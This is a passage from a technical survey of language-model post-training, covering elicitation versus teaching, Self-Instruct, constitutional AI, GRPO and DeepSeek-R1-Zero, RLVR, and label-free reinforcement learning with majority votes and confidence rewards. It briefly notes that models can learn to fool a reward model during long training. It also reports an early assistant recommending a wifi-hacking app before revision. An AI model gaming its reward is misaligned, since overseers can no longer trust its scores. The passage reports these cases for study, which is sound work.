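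A stronger version of the hypothesis holds that later training can never go beyond what pretraining supplied. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) argues for this view, citing a model that reasoned as well as OpenAI's o1-preview after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026), in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, tested the idea by leaving out pretraining. They took the design of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, started from random weights, and trained on about 100 billion tokens of questions with worked solutions. A model with 14 billion parameters trained this way solved 51 per cent of the problems in a competitive programming test. A fully pretrained model of the same design solved 60 per cent after the same fine-tuning and less than 9 per cent without it.

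This disproves the stronger version of the claim, since enough later training can teach difficult skills from scratch. But 100 billion tokens is more than 130,000 times the size of LIMA's dataset and a third of the number used to pretrain GPT-3. Hassid and colleagues note that solutions like these often come from other models, so some of the benefit of pretraining may have come through the data. The skills were also narrow, and models trained only on maths did badly at programming. Pretraining remains much more important for questions that need broad knowledge of the world, which these tests hardly covered.

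Fine-tuning can also add facts, though it may make models more likely to make things up. Raghavendra and colleagues found that a model already fine-tuned on multi-step questions was better than a base model at learning and using news from after its pretraining. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites studies in which forcing in new knowledge at this stage made models invent more.

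The original claim therefore describes small amounts of tuning and conversational manner fairly well, but it is a poor general account of post-training. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) is consistent with this assessment. In its experiments on a model with about a billion parameters, a minimal number of examples taught the model the form of an answer, and its reasoning improved later, during reinforcement learning. Whether that later improvement is itself elicitation is disputed.

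### Telling elicitation from teaching

A model can score higher after training without gaining a new ability. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose asking what the base model can produce with a realistic amount of sampling and search. Training elicits an ability if it makes such behaviour more frequent, and creates one if it adds behaviour that the base model could not produce with that much sampling and search. The amount has to be realistic because a language model gives almost every sequence of tokens some tiny probability.

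The penalty in RLHF favours elicitation. By the formula given earlier, an answer that starts out a million times less probable than another needs a reward 13.8β higher to become equally probable. Even then, the model has to produce the rare answer during training before the reward can make it more probable.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much a model had to absorb from its training examples:

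excess description length = the sum of the losses on each new example just before training on it − the number of examples × the final loss on test examples

Suppose two models begin by guessing the answers to yes-or-no questions, with a loss of 1 bit per question, and both end at 0.1 bits after 1,000 examples. The first reaches 0.1 bits after 10 examples and has absorbed about 9 bits. The second improves steadily over all 1,000 and has absorbed about 450. The first probably had the ability already, although both models started and ended with the same loss. Donoway and colleagues warn that learning the answer format also causes a quick early improvement, which researchers could mistake for something deeper.

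In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on labels generated by a pretrained Claude model, then used it to train an assistant. On average, the assistant matched one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and coding. The pretrained model had evidently learned enough about what makes an answer helpful to produce useful labels. The researchers also tested an invented preference for poems that mention the sun. Labels from a pretrained Llama model did no better than chance, because the model could not have learned this preference from pretraining, so someone would have to supply it.

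In a convincing experiment, researchers would first give the base model a good prompt and sample perhaps 1,000 answers to each problem in a new set. They would check the reasoning as well as the answers, to rule out lucky guesses. They would then fine-tune one copy on examples that showed only the required format and another on full solutions. If the base model had already solved most of the problems at least occasionally, and the format-only copy did as well as the other, the training had elicited the ability. If the base model almost never succeeded, and only full solutions helped, with performance rising steadily as more were added, the training had taught it. The second conclusion would always be less certain, because a model that fails 1,000 times might still succeed in a million attempts.

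## Labels written by models and rewards checked by programs

Developers have found two substitutes for much of the writing and ranking that InstructGPT's contractors did. A language model can write the examples or make the comparisons. In subjects such as mathematics and programming, a program can check whether an answer is right.

### Instructions and answers from a model

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to generate its own instruction-tuning data. They and their labmates wrote 175 tasks, each with an instruction and one example. A program then prompted GPT-3 for new instructions by showing it eight existing ones, six written by people and two that GPT-3 had generated earlier. Further prompts produced an input and an output for each new instruction. For classification tasks, GPT-3 generated the label first and then an input to fit it, because generating the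 input first skewed the examples towards one label. In a task about spotting grammatical errors, for instance, most of the sentences it generated were correct. A filter discarded instructions too similar to existing ones. The process yielded 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples.

One of the researchers checked 200 of the examples GPT-3 had written and found that only 58 per cent had an acceptable output. Fine-tuning on this flawed data still raised GPT-3's ROUGE score on 119 unfamiliar research tasks from 6.8 to 39.9. An early InstructGPT, trained on human demonstrations, scored 40.8. Without tuning, GPT-3 mostly wrote irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop where it should, so even a wrong answer in the right form could help. Since GPT-3 had written the training answers, most of the gain must have come from drawing out abilities the model already had. This is weak supervision,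 because a model made the labels and many were wrong.

The outputs can also be written by people. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) took passages from the web as answers and had a model write an instruction to fit each one. The model then picked the best pairs for training. After two rounds, their version of LLaMA beat every other LLaMA-based model on a public leaderboard, apart from those trained on another model's answers.

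In distillation, a weaker "student" model is trained on the answers of a stronger "teacher". The chatbot Alpaca is an early example. According to *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023), its developers generated requests with the Self-Instruct method and took the answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Distillation can give a student abilities it lacked, but the student also copies the teacher's mistakes and may pick up traits that no reader would notice in the data. Distillation also saves less human work than it seems to, because the teacher's own training used human labels.

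### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's constitutional AI uses a model as a judge. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. They wrote 16 principles and used them as follows:

1. They took an assistant that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless, and gave it a prompt meant to provoke a harmful answer. Asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app.
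2. A program drew a principle at random and asked the assistant to critique its answer accordingly. The critique noted that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
3. The program asked for a revised answer, and the assistant now advised against hacking. It went through four rounds of critique and revision for each prompt.
4. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.
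5. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. Another model, the feedback model, received both answers with a randomly drawn principle and had to choose between A and B. One principle asked which answer a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.
6. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and on human comparisons of helpfulness.
7. They used the reward model for reinforcement learning, as in RLHF.

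The label in step 6 is a probability. If the feedback model gives "A" a probability of 0.6 and "B" 0.2 (invented numbers), these are scaled to add up to 1 and become 0.75 and 0.25. The loss for the pair is then lowest when the reward model scores A higher than B by ln 3 (about 1.1), which corresponds to a 75 per cent chance that A is better. Such labels worked much better than labels rounded to 0 or 1. When the feedback model reasoned in writing before choosing, it became overconfident, and the researchers got better results by limiting its probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6.

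People still wrote the principles, the sample critiques and judgements that showed the models what to do, and 42,496 of the 182,831 harmful prompts. They also made 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness, about 43 per cent of the comparisons used to train the reward model. The method therefore removed human labels for harmlessness but kept them for helpfulness. Under the definitions used here, the harmlessness labels are weak supervision because a model made the judgements, although Bai and colleagues call them "self-supervised".

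Crowd workers rated the resulting assistant as more harmless than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and it hardly ever gave evasive answers. The comparison favoured the new method, however, because these workers were told to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one, while those who labelled the older assistant's training data had simply picked the more harmless answer. Still, the change shows an advantage of written principles, since Anthropic could revise its aim by rewriting a few sentences instead of collecting new labels. With too much training, the assistant became preachy and told people who asked offensive questions that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

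Other developers have also used models to compare answers for helpfulness. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a helpfulness reward model trained on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by the company's V3 model. V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order because a judge may favour whichever comes first. DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner.

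### Group-relative training

Because a model can learn to fool a reward model during long training, DeepSeek avoided reward models for reasoning tasks and used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program or a reference answer decides whether an output is correct. Its algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write a group of answers to the same problem and compares each with the rest:

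advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model writes eight answers and two are correct. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in the correct answers and lowers it for every token in the wrong ones, in proportion to the advantages. A limit on the size of each update and a KL penalty keep the model from changing too abruptly.

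| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Correct answers affect training most when they are rare, but the model learns nothing from a group with no correct answers. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 answers will contain no correct ones 98 per cent of the time. The method also scores each answer as a whole, so a lucky guess after bad reasoning gets the same reward as a sound solution.

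PPO, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, uses a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an answer should score. GRPO instead uses the average score of a group of answers to the same question, which saves memory and computing power. In DeepSeek's test on maths problems, a carefully tuned PPO came close to GRPO's results.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek applied this method to the base model of V3, which has 671 billion parameters, without first instruction-tuning it. DeepSeek prompted the model to write out its reasoning and then its answer. The model received one reward for a correct answer and another for using the required format, and neither depended on the content of the reasoning. The model wrote about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps, each with 32 problems and 16 answers per problem.

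The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, and beat the average human competitor. Its answers also grew longer, and it checked its work more often and tried other approaches, though it was given no examples of this during reinforcement learning. At one point in training, its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly.

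R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. It also followed instructions poorly, scoring 46.6 on a standard test where the ordinary V3 chatbot scored 86.1. This is unsurprising, since its rewards covered only correctness and format. To make DeepSeek-R1, the version meant for users, DeepSeek again used human annotators, who rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style. A model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. A further reward for keeping to one language made the text easier to read but slightly reduced accuracy. DeepSeek warns that R1's lively first-person reasoning reflects these choices by its engineers and could lead users to trust it too much.

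Only the last stage of R1-Zero's training did without worked human solutions. The base model had already learned from a great deal of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. To check whether R1-Zero's success depended on text from earlier reasoning models, DeepSeek repeated the experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before the first reasoning model. The resulting model scored 22.3 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 per cent for the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2-Math-7B. This makes copying from reasoning models an unlikely explanation, but Qwen2-Math-7B had learned from mathematics written by people.

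### What a program needs in order to check an answer

Some rewards require a reference answer for each problem. DeepSeek used 26,000 maths problems and 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with such answers, and left out mathematical proofs because it had no good way to check them. When a person supplied the reference answer, the model's final answer is supervised but its reasoning is only weakly supervised, because the label shows only indirectly whether the steps were sound.

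For programming problems, a computer can run the code on tests, but someone has to write the tests. DeepSeek had a model write them for 7,655 contest problems. To make the automatic reward reliable, it then checked the tests against code that programmers had submitted to the contests, using correct submissions to remove faulty tests and incorrect submissions to find tests that caught mistakes.

Other problems need only a general checker. He, Zuo and colleagues point out in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) that checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. A formula for an integral can be hard to find, but a program can test a proposed formula by calculating its values at a few points. A proof may take a mathematician years, while the proof checker Lean can verify it in seconds if someone has written it in Lean's formal language.

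*Absolute Zero* (2025) extends this idea to the problems. A model proposes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. For example, a program that reverses a list and then drops the first item turns [1, 2, 3] into [2, 1]. The model can then practise three tasks: predicting the output from the program and the input, finding an input that gives a known output, and writing a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs. Running code can check the answer in each case. Nobody has to write problems or solutions, although the model still starts from pretraining on human text.

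Rewards can also come from raw text. He et al. describe reinforcement pretraining, in which a model reasons before predicting the next token of an ordinary document and receives a reward if the prediction is correct. In a variant called RLP, the reward is how much the reasoning raises the log probability of the correct token. For example, if the model reads the earlier sentence about seven people splitting a bill of £84 and gives "12" a probability of 0.1 without reasoning and 0.8 after writing out the division (invented numbers), the reward is ln 0.8 − ln 0.1 = 2.08.

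| Source of the reward | What people supply | Kind of supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | A problem and its answer | Supervised for the answer, weak for the reasoning |
| Unit tests | A problem and usually some help with the tests | Weak: a rule makes the label and can miss errors |
| Proof checker | A statement to prove and the checker | Weak in form, though the verdict on a formal proof is highly reliable |
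| Absolute Zero | A programming language and the rules of the exercise | The same, with no human labels for any problem |
| Next token of a document | The document | Self-supervised, even though the method is reinforcement learning |

He and colleagues call the methods in the last three rows unsupervised, meaning that no person supplies the right answers. The term is reasonable, but it groups a proof checker with a reward for a model's agreement with itself, which has no outside check. They expect outside checks to remain useful for longer, because a compiler doesn't become less reliable as the model improves.

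Even when the checker is reliable, the steps around it may not be. In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained models on maths problems without reference answers. The most common of a model's eight answers became the candidate, and the model received a positive reward for it only if Lean verified it. Averaged over nine tests, all three models they tried came within about 0.3 points of the results from training with correct answers. But 15.5 per cent of the answers that the system accepted were wrong, mainly because the software that translated each problem from ordinary language into Lean sometimes made mistakes, so Lean could correctly verify a statement that didn't match the problem.

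### Does RLVR teach or elicit?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether RLVR gives models new abilities. They measured pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* answers is correct. This invented example with two problems shows why *k* matters:

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
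|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 2% | 2% | 99% |
| After RLVR | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants a single answer, yet it can no longer solve problem B.

They found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better when *k* was small, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of maths problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more than its trained counterpart at *k* = 128. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent during RLVR, while pass@256 fell. By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every *k*.

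With so many attempts, a base model could reach some right answers by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on the hardest school maths problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. The base model also gave the trained model's answers a high probability on the only two problems they checked. Making the trained model's output more random did not close the gap between the two models.

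This is strong evidence about the models Yue and colleagues tested, but most were fairly small and some had little training. One of the programming models had trained for 832 steps, less than a tenth as many as R1-Zero. They left open whether more training, or practice at tasks with many rounds of interaction, would produce new abilities. Longer training does not always overcome the limits of a small model. When DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, it scored 47.0 per cent on AIME 2024, while a model of the same size distilled from R1 scored 72.6 per cent.

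One reply, from *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), is that pass@256 falls because the model trains too much on problems it can already solve. This makes its answers less varied, which lowers the score and can hide new abilities. The researchers tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, including some from a test that was not part of the training data. When the researchers trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's level.

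These results show that RLVR need not narrow what a model can do. They are weaker evidence that it teaches something entirely new, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average will still fail 256 times in a row 77 per cent of the time. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) is more pessimistic about standard methods. It finds that they weaken a model's ability to solve problems that the base model solves only occasionally. It proposes a way to protect those abilities but does not claim to add new ones.

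The newest evidence for elicitation is from November 2026. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) tested a model with about a billion parameters at 13 checkpoints during RLVR. On school maths problems, pass@1 rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent and pass@256 from 94.5 to 96.9. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal values, to detect planted reasoning mistakes. The probes did about equally well at every checkpoint, so the model apparently did not get better at representing mistakes. But the test was mild, because accuracy improved by only 3.3 points and the model could already solve nearly all the problems within 256 attempts, which left little room to learn new ones. The rise in pass@256 is also contrary to the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found.

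*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found signs of both effects in a model's features, which are patterns of internal activity that researchers can link to a meaning. Most of the features that RLVR strengthened were already active in the base model's reasoning, but 13 became measurably linked to reasoning only during training. Those 13 may still have existed in the base model and served another purpose.

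Elicitation and teaching may be harder to separate than participants in this debate assume. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR improves small steps a model can already perform, which lets the model complete long chains of reasoning it could not complete before. Suppose a problem takes 30 steps, and a base model gets each one right 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others. It will solve the whole problem about twice in 10 million attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises the rate to 95 per cent a step, it will succeed 21 per cent of the time. Although the base model could already perform every step, this counts as a new ability by the test Li and Liu proposed, since no realistic amount of sampling from the base model would have produced the solution.

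## Training on a model's own agreement and confidence

Label-free reinforcement learning rewards a model for giving the same answer repeatedly or for being confident as it writes, without outside information from reference answers, unit tests or proof checkers. Early in training, this often works about as well as using gold labels, but longer training often ruins the model. The early success is the more puzzling result, because a model's repeated answers seem to contain no information about the right answer that the model did not already have.

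### Votes and confidence as rewards

*TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, uses a majority vote. A program takes the model's most common final answer to a problem as the label, even if it has less than half the votes, and rewards the answers that match it. Training then proceeds as in GRPO. In the earlier example, where five of eight answers were 42, each 42 has an advantage of +0.77 and each other answer −1.29. The method is called "test-time" because it was first used to train a model on the unlabelled questions of the test it would then be scored on.

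*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) collects results from several such methods. With TTRL, the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three maths tests rose from 35.3 to 65.0 per cent. A version trained with gold labels reached 62.0, but its training used other problems, so the comparison favours TTRL.

Confidence rewards use the probabilities that the model gave to tokens as it wrote. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) proposes self-certainty, on the grounds that models are often less confident when a task is unfamiliar. Self-certainty measures how far the next-token probabilities are from being all equal, averaged over the answer. For one position and a vocabulary of *V* tokens:

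self-certainty = −ln *V* − the average of ln *p* over all *V* tokens

A similar reward is the negative of the entropy, where entropy is −1 times the sum of *p* × ln *p*. The table shows both rewards for a vocabulary of four words. The middle row has the probabilities from the "So long and thanks for" example.

| Next-token probabilities | Self-certainty | Negative entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | −1.386 |
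| 0.44, 0.33, 0.15, 0.08 | 0.202 | −1.214 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.075 | −0.168 |

Other versions reward the probability of the whole answer, or the average log probability of the tokens the model wrote, which is the negative of the cross-entropy loss on its own text.

Across six models, training on self-certainty gave between 76 and 111 per cent of the improvement that gold labels gave. Qwen2.5-1.5B, the most striking case, rose from 4.6 to 62.1 per cent on two maths tests, compared with 65.4 per cent with gold labels. This training used no gold labels, so the model probably knew most of the mathematics already and learned to present its answers properly. He et al. cite earlier work that also attributes the early gains to learning the output format.

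### Sharpening

He and colleagues argue that all these rewards do the same thing, which is to make the model's existing preferences stronger. They call this sharpening. For a majority vote it follows from the formula given earlier for the best result under a KL penalty, which multiplies each answer's probability by *e*^(*r*/β) and rescales. The reward *r* is 1 for the majority answer and 0 for the rest. If the majority answer has probability *p*, then:

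new *p* = *p* × *e*^(1/β) / (*p* × *e*^(1/β) + 1 − *p*)

Each round therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by *e*^(1/β). With β = 1 and a starting probability of 0.40:

| Round | Odds | Probability of the majority answer |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.81 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 4.93 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 13.4 | 0.93 |

The formula contains nothing about whether the answer is right, so a wrong majority answer gains probability just as fast.

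These rounds are idealised, because a real gradient step moves the model only part of the way that a round does here. The series also assumes that the penalty in each round is measured from the latest model. If it were measured from the original model throughout, the rise would stop at 0.64. Still, He and colleagues saw the predicted pattern when they trained a model on four problems separately, with 1,024 answers per step. The most common answer began with 7 to 15 per cent of the votes, kept its lead throughout, and had at least 98.5 per cent after 50 steps. Their argument about confidence rewards is similar but less complete. An answer that is already probable under the model usually earns more reward, which makes it more probable still, though self-certainty does not follow this rule exactly.

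On this account, label-free training can help a great deal, but only up to a limit. Suppose that on each of 100 problems a model gives its most common answer 40 per cent of the time, and that this answer is right for 70 of them. Complete sharpening would raise the model's accuracy from roughly 30 to 70 per cent, but make it wrong every time on the other 30 problems. Collecting more votes would not help with those. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between errors caused by drawing only a few answers and errors that remain because the model's most common answer is wrong. Larger samples reduce the first kind, but the second generally cannot be identified without outside supervision.

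### From early gains to collapse

To see how this works over a long run, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems, once with majority votes and once with gold labels. At first, training on votes worked as well as or better than training on gold labels on three sets of competition problems. Later, the model's answers became more consistent with one another, but its test scores fell and its rewards matched the gold labels less often. The team tried five label-free rewards and varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of answers per problem. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. The most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

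The rewards failed in different ways:

| Reward | What happened |
|---|---|
| Majority vote, self-certainty | Accuracy declined slowly |
| Probability of the whole answer | Answers became very short |
| Negative entropy, average log probability | Answers filled up with repeated text |

The last two failures follow from how the reward is calculated. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a 100-token answer 0.00003, so rewarding the probability of the whole answer favours short answers. Averaging over tokens removes this bias, but once a phrase is repeating, the next token is almost certain, so more repetition raises the average.

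He et al. also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, rewarding average log probability. They checked the answer it gave when it always chose the most probable token. For 22 problems, the correctness of this answer did not change, while the model's confidence in it rose. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

However, training on one problem could help the model solve others. The researchers chose six problems on which the highest-reward answer was mostly wrong and trained the model on each separately. Every time, it learned to solve two other problems that it had been getting wrong. It had also learned to solve these two when trained on them directly, so its confidence already favoured the right answers there. Making the model more confident in general was enough for it to give those answers.

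The number of training problems mattered more than most settings. With 128 or fewer, the model stayed stable for 600 steps, but with 512 or more it collapsed. When He and colleagues repeated some of these runs with three random seeds, training on 32 problems never caused a collapse and training on 512 always did. Training on 40 competition problems raised scores on those problems and on a separate competition. Even training on 32 problems chosen because the majority answer was nearly always wrong improved scores on other tests. The researchers suggest that with so few problems the model memorises its answers through small, local changes, without changing its general behaviour much. After 600 steps, the model trained on 512 problems had moved about twice as far from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, as the one trained on 32. This may explain why small sets don't cause collapse,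 but it doesn't explain why training on mostly wrong answers improves scores.

### Why wrong votes can still teach

Wilson and colleagues point out that TTRL did better than sharpening should allow. On one maths test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's most common answer among 64 was right 66.4 per cent of the time before training and 85.2 per cent afterwards. In their own experiment, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on majority votes for 20 steps and tested it on 134 hard problems outside the training set. The base model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of these, and training corrected 13 of them, or 20 per cent. Comparing two halves of the same set of answers gave a chance rate of only 7 per cent. If training only strengthened the most common answer to each problem, these corrections should not have happened.

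The proposed explanation is that a label's effect depends on the other labels in the batch. A gradient step adds up the changes computed from perhaps 100 or 200 problems and applies the total to one shared set of weights. In batches of 64 or more problems, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's answer to it. In the first batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but by a linear estimate the combined update still made the right answer more likely on 82 per cent of them.

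What matters, then, is whether the mistakes in a batch add up. Wilson and colleagues compare the update from votes with the one that gold labels would have produced from the same answers:

vote update = (1 − *s*) × gold update + a part at right angles to it

The shrinkage, *s*, is the fraction of the gold update that is missing from the update based on votes. The misdirection is the length of the second part divided by the length of the gold update. Shrinkage does little harm because it acts like a smaller step size, but misdirection moves the model in a direction the gold labels would not. After 20 steps, the shrinkage was 0.02 and the misdirection was 0.24, so the angle between the two updates was 14 degrees.

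If 64 mistakes each push the weights one unit in unrelated directions, the pushes mostly cancel and add up to about 8 units. Four times as many mistakes add up to only about 16. The gold updates for different problems partly share a direction, and the total in that direction grows fourfold when the batch does. In a large enough batch, unrelated mistakes therefore become small relative to the useful signal, however many there are. Mistakes that share a direction add up as fast as the signal does, so a larger batch doesn't remove their effect.

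To test this, the researchers measured gradients on five models and compared updates by their cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Even two updates from gold labels are far from parallel when they come from different problems. The researchers therefore split the problems into halves and checked whether the update from votes on one half matched the gold-label update on the other half as closely as the two halves' gold-label updates matched each other. The last column estimates the cosine for a very large batch, and sampling error can push this estimate slightly above 1.

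| Model | Gold against gold | Votes against gold | Large-batch estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 |

On average, votes and gold labels pushed all five models in the same direction. Wilson and colleagues then corrupted the gold labels in two ways. In one version, they flipped labels at random. In the other, they flipped about as many by marking the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest incorrect answers right.

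| Share of labels flipped | Large-batch cosine, random flips | Large-batch cosine, flips by rule |
|---|---|---|
| about 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| about 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| about 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

If a fraction ε of the labels is flipped at random, the expected update is (1 − 2ε) times the update from gold labels. At 30 per cent, it points the same way but is only 40 per cent as long. The rule instead trains the model to be brief on every problem, and at the same error rate it pushes the model slightly away from the gold direction.

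Votes do better than confidence on the same test. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, self-certainty had a cosine of 0.902, or 0.969 after correcting for answer length, because it gives higher scores to the same kind of answer on every problem. The corrected figures for the two Llama models were lower, at 0.76 and 0.79.

The comparison that found a close match between votes and gold labels leaves out problems for which the model's sampled answers were all right or all wrong, because gold labels produce no update there. When every answer is wrong, a vote still produces an update, which necessarily rewards a mistake. Including these problems for Qwen3-4B-Base hardly changed the large-batch cosine (0.985), but it raised the misdirection in a batch of 256 from 0.43 to 0.75. On a set of very hard problems, most of the update could come from problems where every answer is wrong.

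Gold labels also produced a better model, even though the two updates agreed at each step. After 20 steps, single-answer accuracy on the full maths test had risen by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with gold labels. But the accuracy of the majority answer among 64 had risen from 74.7 per cent to only 77.2 with votes, compared with 84.5 with gold labels. Votes therefore improved the model's consistency nearly as much as gold labels did, but corrected far fewer of its wrong majority answers. Doubling the batch did not close the gap. One reason may be that errors at different steps were slightly related. Their average cosine was 0.030, much lower than the 0.400 for gold updates but well above the 0.001 for a random reward, and they accumulated slightly faster than expected by chance.

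These runs lasted 26 steps, while He and colleagues' most stable run collapsed after 1,000, so the two papers mostly describe different periods of training. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* gives good reasons why early training on votes works, and its evidence that errors slowly build up is consistent with the later collapse.

### How many problems pull each other down

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, tries to explain why collapse depends on the number of training problems. Some weights affect one problem much more than the rest, while other weights shift the answers to all problems the same way, for example by making a particular number or format more likely. With *N* problems, a problem-specific weight gets about 1/*N* of the training signal, while a shared weight gets signal from every problem.

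Suppose half the problems lean towards "yes" and half towards "no", and chance gives the shared weights a slight push towards "yes". The votes for "yes" become a little more decisive and the votes for "no" a little less, so the next update pushes towards "yes" again. This continues as long as the problems are undecided. In Ding's simplest model, with three votes per problem, it stops once the preferred answer has a probability above about 79 per cent. Training makes each problem more decided, but more slowly when there are many, which gives the shared push more time to grow. Collapse begins at roughly this number of problems:

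critical number = ln(1/δ) / (λ² × *G*)

Here δ is the size of the initial chance push, λ is the strength of the shared effect and *G* is larger when the model starts out less decided. Halving λ makes the critical number about four times as large. In one simulation the critical number was about 536. Above it, the average reward approached 1 while accuracy fell from 80 to 50 per cent, because every problem ended up with the same answer.

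Ding also trained a small transformer to judge whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. A version in which shared shifts cancelled out never collapsed. Collapse returned when Ding added a shared shift back, and in the ordinary version it became more common as the number of problems increased. These results are good evidence for the mechanism in a small network. The numerical predictions were much less successful. Forecasts based on the network before it was trained on votes were right in 71 per cent of cases, no better than always predicting collapse, and one network that should have been safe according to the theory collapsed in 17 of 42 runs.

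Rewarding the network for keeping its pooled answers balanced did not solve the problem either. The reward stopped the network from giving one answer to everything, but the network settled on another pattern unrelated to the task, and accuracy still fell to chance. Ding did not test a pretrained language model, and the model studied by He and colleagues degraded but was not shown to give one answer to everything. The theory is therefore a plausible but unconfirmed explanation of the threshold in their study.

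### Weak models and popular mistakes

Most successes involve models that were already fairly good at maths. In *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning*, Roy, Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues (2025) ran the same training on Qwen2.5 models of different sizes and tested them on 500 maths problems.

| Model | Before training | Majority vote | Self-certainty | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 23.4% | 0.0% | 20.8% | 33.8% |
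| 1.5 billion | 3.8% | 53.6% | 47.0% | 57.4% |
| 3 billion | 54.2% | 63.8% | 59.6% | 64.4% |
| 7 billion | 58.2% | 73.6% | 72.2% | 73.8% |

The smallest model often had no correct answer among its attempts, so voting could only produce a wrong one. Its starting score would not have predicted this, since the 1.5-billion model started much lower and improved greatly with training. The 1.5-billion model did better on an easier test, which suggests that it could do the mathematics but often failed to give its answer in a form the test accepted. Gains on one test could also hide losses on another. Self-certainty training raised the 3-billion model's score here by 5 points but cut its score on school maths problems from 73 to 27 per cent.

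Roy and colleagues made training work for the smallest model by starting with easy problems, adding synthetic practice problems and ignoring any problem on which no two answers agreed. The model then reached 32.8 per cent, nearly as high as with gold labels.

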